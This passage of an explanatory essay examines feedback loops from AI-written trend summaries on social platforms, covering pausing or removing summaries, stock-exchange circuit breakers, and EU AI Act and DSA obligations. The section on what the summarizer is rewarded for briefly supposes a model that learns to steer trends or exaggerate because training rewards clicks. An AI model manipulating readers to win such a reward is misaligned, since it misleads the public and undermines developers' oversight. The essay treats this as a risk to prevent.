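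In June 2018, Facebook removed Trending altogether, saying that it was available in only five countries and accounted for less than 1.5 percent of clicks to news publishers on average. Removing a summary sets its gain to zero, and the company apparently lost little by doing so. Facebook does not seem to have published how the removal changed what people posted, so the episode can't be used to estimate the size of the loop. A company can also remove summaries only where errors do the most damage. In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after they had put false headlines under the BBC's name, but kept them for other kinds of apps.

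A temporary pause is a milder measure, and stock exchanges have long used it. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, the market closes for the day. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic safeguard halted trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause may have stopped the cascade of selling, but buyers might have returned anyway.

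China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rules paused trading after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market after a fall of 7 percent. The market closed early on the first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rules. A common explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which traders who see a halt approaching hurry to sell before it starts, and their selling triggers it. The narrow gap between the two limits probably strengthened the effect.

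On a platform, a pause would hide or freeze the summary while people continued to post. Its effect depends on why the topic is prominent. The topic in the earlier example draws 70 posts an hour without a trending label and 112 with one, and the label requires 100. If the platform hides the label for an hour, activity drops to 70 and the label does not come back. A topic that draws 110 posts an hour without the label would regain it immediately. A short pause can therefore release a topic that has locked in, with little effect on topics that are popular without the label.

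A pause does much less for a loop with only one stable point. If the platform hides topic B's summary for one round, activity falls from 15 to 6, but it is back above 14 five rounds after the summary returns. The pause doesn't change the gain, so the loop settles at the same point as before. A pause could still give editors time to check a story, but one triggered by a sudden rise in activity will often hide summaries of real emergencies, because few topics rise faster.

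### What the summarizer is rewarded for

The incentive to steer trends is easier to prevent than to detect. A developer can score summaries against the posts and verified facts available when the model wrote them, before any reader could react. If the model also makes forecasts, the developer can score only the unpublished ones. The developer also has to keep clicks and later trends out of the model's input and ignore them when choosing between trained versions of the model, because that choice can reward influence even if training does not.

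A platform that declines to train its summarizer on predicted clicks may make less money. Such training made Meta's ads more effective, and the platform would give up any similar benefit. It would also have to resist choosing the headline style that wins an ordinary A/B test, which is how many companies make such decisions.

Changing the incentive protects against a summarizer that learns to exaggerate. It does not lower the gain, so the accidental loop still needs damping or one of the other changes.

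### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. Article 15(4), as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers of certain systems to minimize the risk that a system's "possibly biased outputs" will affect its later inputs, and to address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

The clause covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products and AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Summarizing trends is not among them. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the list, but the final law left them out. Even if summarizers were high-risk, the clause probably wouldn't cover one with fixed weights,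 because it does not continue to learn.

The clause does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Other parts of the AI Act apply more directly to trend summaries. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes the rules for high-risk systems from those for general-purpose models, which include large language models like Grok. The rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent of the feedback-loop clause. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of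 the EU AI Act*. One of them requires companies to disclose that AI wrote a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Many trend summaries probably fall under this rule, but disclosure alone does not slow a loop.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is more likely to matter. Its Article 34 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including their algorithms. These risks include harm to public debate, elections and public security, though the Act does not name feedback loops. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. Both duties have applied to X since August 2023.

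The European Commission already treats Grok's functions on X as part of the service that X has to assess. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly dealt with the risks of adding them, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation also covers whether X should have submitted a risk report before deploying them, but it centers on sexualized images rather than summaries. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the switch to a Grok-based ranker, IT-Online reported.

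A case against TikTok addresses this kind of loop more directly. On November 6, 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the concern is that the feed keeps recommending similar videos based on a user's earlier interactions, including videos about sadness or body image. This is a feedback loop between one person and a recommender. If the finding stands, a regulator could make a similar argument about a trends page that amplifies trends its own summaries started.

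The DSA therefore covers X's trend summaries in principle, but a regulator would have to connect the loop to a systemic risk. That would be much easier for a false report of a missile attack than for a summary that makes people talk about the mayor instead of a flooded detour. Enforcement is uncertain even where the harm is plain. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what to expect from regulators in more contested cases if they cannot enforce the law against sexual images of children.

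Amazon's store also counts as a very large platform, so the same duties apply to its review highlights. Digg's news site would have to grow enormously before the duties applied to it.
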